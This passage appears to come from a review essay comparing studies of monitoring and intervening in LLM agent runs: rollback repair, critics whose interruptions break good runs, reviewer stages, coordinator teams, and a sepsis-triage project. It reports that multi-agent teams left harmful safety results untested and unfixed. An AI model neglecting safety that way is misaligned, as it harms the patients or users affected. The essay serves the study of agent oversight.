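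Neither kind of feedback improved on a plain rerun, but both were weak. Each included the failed run's final answer and a general request to look for mistakes, but nothing else from its trajectory, so the result is poor evidence about a supervisor that reads the whole run.

The published figures also suggest that the full reruns rescued fewer tasks than expected. If a system stays the same between runs, a task is as likely to fail and then pass as it is to pass and then fail. Just over half of the reruns of successful tasks failed. At that rate, about 34 of the 64 successful tasks would fail if all were rerun, so rerunning every failed task once should rescue about 34. With three tries, the same reasoning gives between 63 and 88 rescues (12% to 16%), but the actual reruns rescued only 37.

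The prompt for full reruns may be one reason. It mentioned an earlier failed or uncertain attempt and asked for only the final answer and a short note about evidence, which could discourage agents from using their tools. The number of API calls is also suspiciously low. Full reruns failed to rescue 499 runs, and three tries at each would make 1,497 attempts, but only 1,021 calls were recorded. Either the count is incomplete or many attempts ended before making a call. A better control would probably narrow the gap without closing it, since the targeted method had only one try and one ordinary rerun should rescue about 6%.

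It's also unclear why the targeted method worked. Nobody replayed the runs from the same suspicious steps without a message, so the benefit could come from the choice of step, the message, or both, as Luan and colleagues acknowledge. The closest comparison is their test of unguided replays from the human-marked steps. Since 81% of those reproduced the original failure, at most 19% can have succeeded, and the true rate is probably much lower because many runs will have failed in a new way.

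A live supervisor would also have to avoid interrupting successful runs, but this experiment used the detector only on failed ones. At least one step reached the 0.50 threshold in each of the 536 failed runs. A detector that sensitive might interrupt many successful runs too.

### Same checkpoint, different message

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) ran the control that Luan and colleagues left out. The repair experiment used single agents rather than teams with divided roles. Each agent ran on a small model, used tools to gather figures and reported a total. One simple program then recalculated the total from the figures the agent had actually received, and another checked whether the agent had made every required tool call.

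Across 120 runs, the checks flagged 55, all of them wrong. Dubey rolled each flagged run back to its last fact-gathering step and let the agent continue from there. The starting point was the same every time, and only the added message changed.

| Message after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| None (resampling) | 16% |
| Use the calculator | 28% |
| Check your work again | 36% |
| The failed check's finding, with the values | 36% |
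| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% |

Naming the failed check clearly beat resampling (p = 0.0005), the only result that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Naming the check raised the success rate over all 120 runs from 52% to 73%. It is less certain that this works better than a general request to look again, because the results for the two methods, 45% and 36%, differ by only about five runs.

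Of the 55 messages with values, 26 contained the correct total, yet these messages recovered no more runs than the general request. Perhaps the agents already had what they needed and only had to redo the work more carefully. If so, the result may not carry over to tasks where the agent lacks information or has chosen a bad strategy.

In a smaller experiment that supports this reading, Dubey introduced five kinds of fault into 25 live runs. A retry fixed four of the five runs in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but it couldn't fix a broken tool, because the agent received the same bad result again. Stopping early was the useful response in those cases. Agents caught in a loop stopped after 10 steps instead of 30.

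### When intervention does more harm than good

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple way to weigh rescues against damage. Suppose a system attempts $N$ tasks and fails a share $p$ of them when left alone. If intervention rescues a share $r$ of those failures, it adds $prN$ successes. The other $(1-p)N$ tasks would have succeeded, and if intervention breaks a share $d$ of them, it removes $(1-p)dN$ successes. Subtracting one from the other and dividing by $N$ gives the change in the success rate:

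$$\Delta = pr - (1-p)d$$

For example, if 30% of runs fail, a supervisor rescues 20% of those, and it breaks 10% of the good runs, then

$$0.3 \times 0.2 - 0.7 \times 0.1 = -0.01$$

The system loses one percentage point because there are more good runs to break than bad runs to rescue, even though the supervisor is twice as likely to rescue a bad run as to break a good one. Intervention improves reliability only if $p > d/(r+d)$, so in this example more than a third of runs must fail.

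Chance contributes to both $r$ and $d$. If researchers run the same system twice with no supervisor, some failures become successes and some successes become failures, and on average these changes cancel out. A high rescue rate therefore can't show whether supervision helps without the matching rate of broken runs. Dittany's tests reported both rates.

Vasudev and colleagues tested intervention on single agents. They trained a small language model as a critic to predict after each step whether the run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning that it would rank a random example from a failed run as riskier than one from a successful run 94% of the time. When the predicted risk passed a threshold, one version of the system undid the agent's last action and let it try again, while the other kept the action and added a warning. The researchers ran each version with and without a correction for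 the critic's overconfidence. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without the critic, followed by the best result from the four combinations.

| Agent's model | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld (household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 54.7 | 18.9 → 14.5 | 5.8 → 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 70.3 | 34.4 → 31.1 | 14.7 → 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 38.0 | 46.7 → 16.7 | 16.1 → 16.6 |

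Even the best version never helped on the two question-answering benchmarks, and it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by 26 points on one and 30 on the other. On ALFWorld, where agents nearly always fail, there were few successes to lose, and the scores rose slightly. The largest gain there, 2.8 points, is close to the smallest the experiment could detect.

Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One question asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the correct answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic interrupted and the agent started searching. The search triggered more interruptions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax-M2.1 on HotPotQA, the share of runs with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Keeping the agent's first answer as a fallback might therefore prevent much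 of that model's loss.

Better prediction wouldn't have helped much. Qwen-3-8B scored 57% on HotPotQA with no intervention, 51% with the critic intervening at one threshold, and 49% with equally frequent interruptions at random moments. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that a critic that predicted failure perfectly and intervened only in runs that were going to fail would gain just 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotPotQA.

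They compared intervention with running every task twice and always keeping the better answer, which would gain 6.7 to 11.0 points. With all three models, a second run rescued more of the failures (23% to 31%) than intervention did (11% to 18%). Both figures assume perfect knowledge of which runs fail, so the second run serves as a control for resampling. A second run takes more compute than redoing a few steps, and picking the better of two answers is difficult in practice. On 19 tasks where one run had succeeded and the other had failed, the critic chose correctly on nine.

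Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks to estimate $p$, $r$ and $d$ before turning intervention on. A pilot that size would have revealed the collapse of MiniMax-M2.1, but it can't settle closer cases. With the rates in the invented example, 50 tasks would produce about three rescues and three or four broken runs, and the estimated change would be uncertain by about 10 points in either direction.

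### Why the studies disagree

The three studies reach quite different conclusions about intervention, and some of the difference comes from what each one measured.

| Study | Runs that fail without help | Failures rescued by resampling | Failures rescued by intervention | Good runs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues | 89% | 7% (three tries) | 20% | Not tested |
| Dubey | 48% | 16% (same checkpoint) | 45% | 0 of 63 |
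| Vasudev and colleagues, HotPotQA, perfect prediction | 30% to 43% | 23% to 31% | 11% to 18% | None, by assumption |

The net benefit of intervention depends heavily on how often the system fails without it. In the experiment by Luan and colleagues, intervention rescued 108 failed runs, more than the 64 that had succeeded without it, so it would have increased total successes even if it had broken every good run. In a system that fails 30% of the time, the same rescue rate would raise the success rate by only 6 percentage points, and breaking 9% of the good runs would cancel that gain. Results from systems that usually fail are therefore weak evidence about supervising systems that usually work.

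The interventions also came at different times. Dubey's checks intervened only after the agent had given an answer that contradicted its own records, so there was definitely something to fix. Vasudev and colleagues' critic acted on a prediction, often before the agent had done anything wrong. A statistical monitor in place of Dubey's checks would have flagged 17% of the correct runs and only 54% of the failures.

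The content of the message probably matters too, though the evidence is less clear. The critic's warning gave no reason, while Luan and colleagues listed specific symptoms. But a general request to look again recovered 36% of failures in Dubey's study and only 4% in Luan and colleagues' when sent at random steps. The type of task may explain more of that gap than the wording does. An agent can easily add up a column of figures again, but a second look doesn't help much if the page it needs won't load.

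Only Luan and colleagues tested teams of agents. In a team, a repaired output also has to work for the agents downstream, which may have adapted to the old kind of output. Neither single-agent study could detect this kind of mismatch, so their rescue rates might be higher than a pipeline would achieve.

### Reviewers built into the pipeline

Many pipelines have no outside supervisor but have one agent check another's work. Barrak measured how often this helps in a pipeline where a planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solves the question after seeing the planner's answer, and a critic gives the final answer. A stage makes a repair when it corrects a wrong answer, and a harm when it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The rates below appear to be percentages of all runs, because the final scores would be impossible if the rates covered only runs where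 the stage received a wrong answer.

| Model | Executor repairs | Executor harms | Critic repairs | Critic harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27 | 0.25 | 2.66 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01 | 0.25 | 3.04 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 2.28 | 1.33 | 5.20 | 0.89 |

The net gain from each stage is its repairs minus its harms, as in the formula from Vasudev and colleagues. The gain is positive at every stage, from about 1 point for GPT-4o as executor to nearly 10 for Claude Sonnet 4 in the same role. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the critic, however, its harms offset almost two thirds of its repairs.

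These rates depend on how many mistakes a model had the chance to fix. In a third of its runs as executor, Claude Sonnet 4 worked from plans by GPT-4o, whose proposed answers were wrong on 40% of one set of exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro never executed GPT-4o's plans, so it had fewer mistakes to repair. GPT-4o executed its own plans in half of its executor runs but repaired very little, which fits the idea that agents built on the same model miss the same mistakes.

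Barrak's critics did better than the critic in *The Intervention Paradox*, perhaps because they read a finished answer and could replace it themselves, whereas the other critic interrupted an agent mid-task and left it to work out what was wrong. But Barrak didn't compare the pipelines with repeated attempts by one model. Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro in a pipeline scored 93.5% on the exam questions, and a single copy scored 92.4%, a difference of three questions out of 263. Asking the single copy three times and taking the most common answer might have done as well.

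### Does a central coordinator contain errors?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. In one kind, the agents worked independently and the system joined their outputs. In another, a coordinator assigned the work and checked the results before combining them. Errors grew 17.2-fold in the teams of independent agents and 4.4-fold in the teams with a coordinator, figures that seem to show that a coordinator makes a large difference.

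Kim and colleagues estimated the factors from the tokens in each run's records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factors don't mean that tasks fail 17 times as often. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would fail less than twice as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the factors next to a theorem about a different quantity, the probability of failure. Under that theorem, $n$ independent agents can multiply a single agent's failure probability by at most $n$. The main experiments used teams of at most four, so a factor of 17.2 can't be a ratio of that kind.

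The effect on success rates was much smaller. Single agents solved 46.6% of tasks, independent agents 37.0%, and teams with a coordinator 46.3%. Independent agents therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and coordinated teams failed about as often as a single agent. The coordinator made up for the loss from dividing the work, but coordinated teams took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, the amplification factor didn't significantly predict success (p = 0.66).

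The average also hides large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, where agents can study filings, news and operations in parallel, coordinated teams scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%. On a Minecraft planning task, where each action depends on the one before, the team scored 28.2% and the single agent 56.8%. These results don't test resampling, because the independent agents didn't vote and the system didn't try to pick the best answer.

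### Nine agents and one safety goal

A coordinator can also miss a problem that a single agent would have caught. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave software projects either to one agent or to a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one project, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than \$1,000 per patient.

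No program can meet both goals. Catching 95% of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people at \$4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 costs \$500 each, which brings the average to at least \$1,445 per patient. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases that the program catches, so a program that treats everyone would get a perfect score. The score therefore depends more on which goal the agents favoured than on how well they worked.

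With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team scored 59 points lower than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but no more than 5 with two other models. In a second project, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

The researchers then tried several kinds of supervision. Requiring the manager, other coders or dedicated reviewers to approve each coder's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished system and allowed to change any file. On the sepsis project, this raised the safety score by an average of 32 points,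 enough to match or beat a single agent. On the recommender, it raised the score by 8.5 points, closing about two thirds of the gap.

Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause is diffusion of responsibility, where members of a group leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, and less likely to fix harmful results when they found them. Differences in testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis project, but only 16% on the recommender, where the link wasn't statistically significant. The researchers only observed these behaviours, so the figures don't prove that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap.

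The sepsis teams already had a central manager, so their results seem to conflict with the idea that a coordinator limits the spread of errors. The difference may lie in what each coordinator examined. In the teams that Kim and colleagues built, the coordinator cross-checked the agents' findings as it combined them into one answer. The sepsis manager divided the program into eight modules and handed them out, but nobody was specifically assigned to run the finished program on patient records until the researchers appointed a safety lead.
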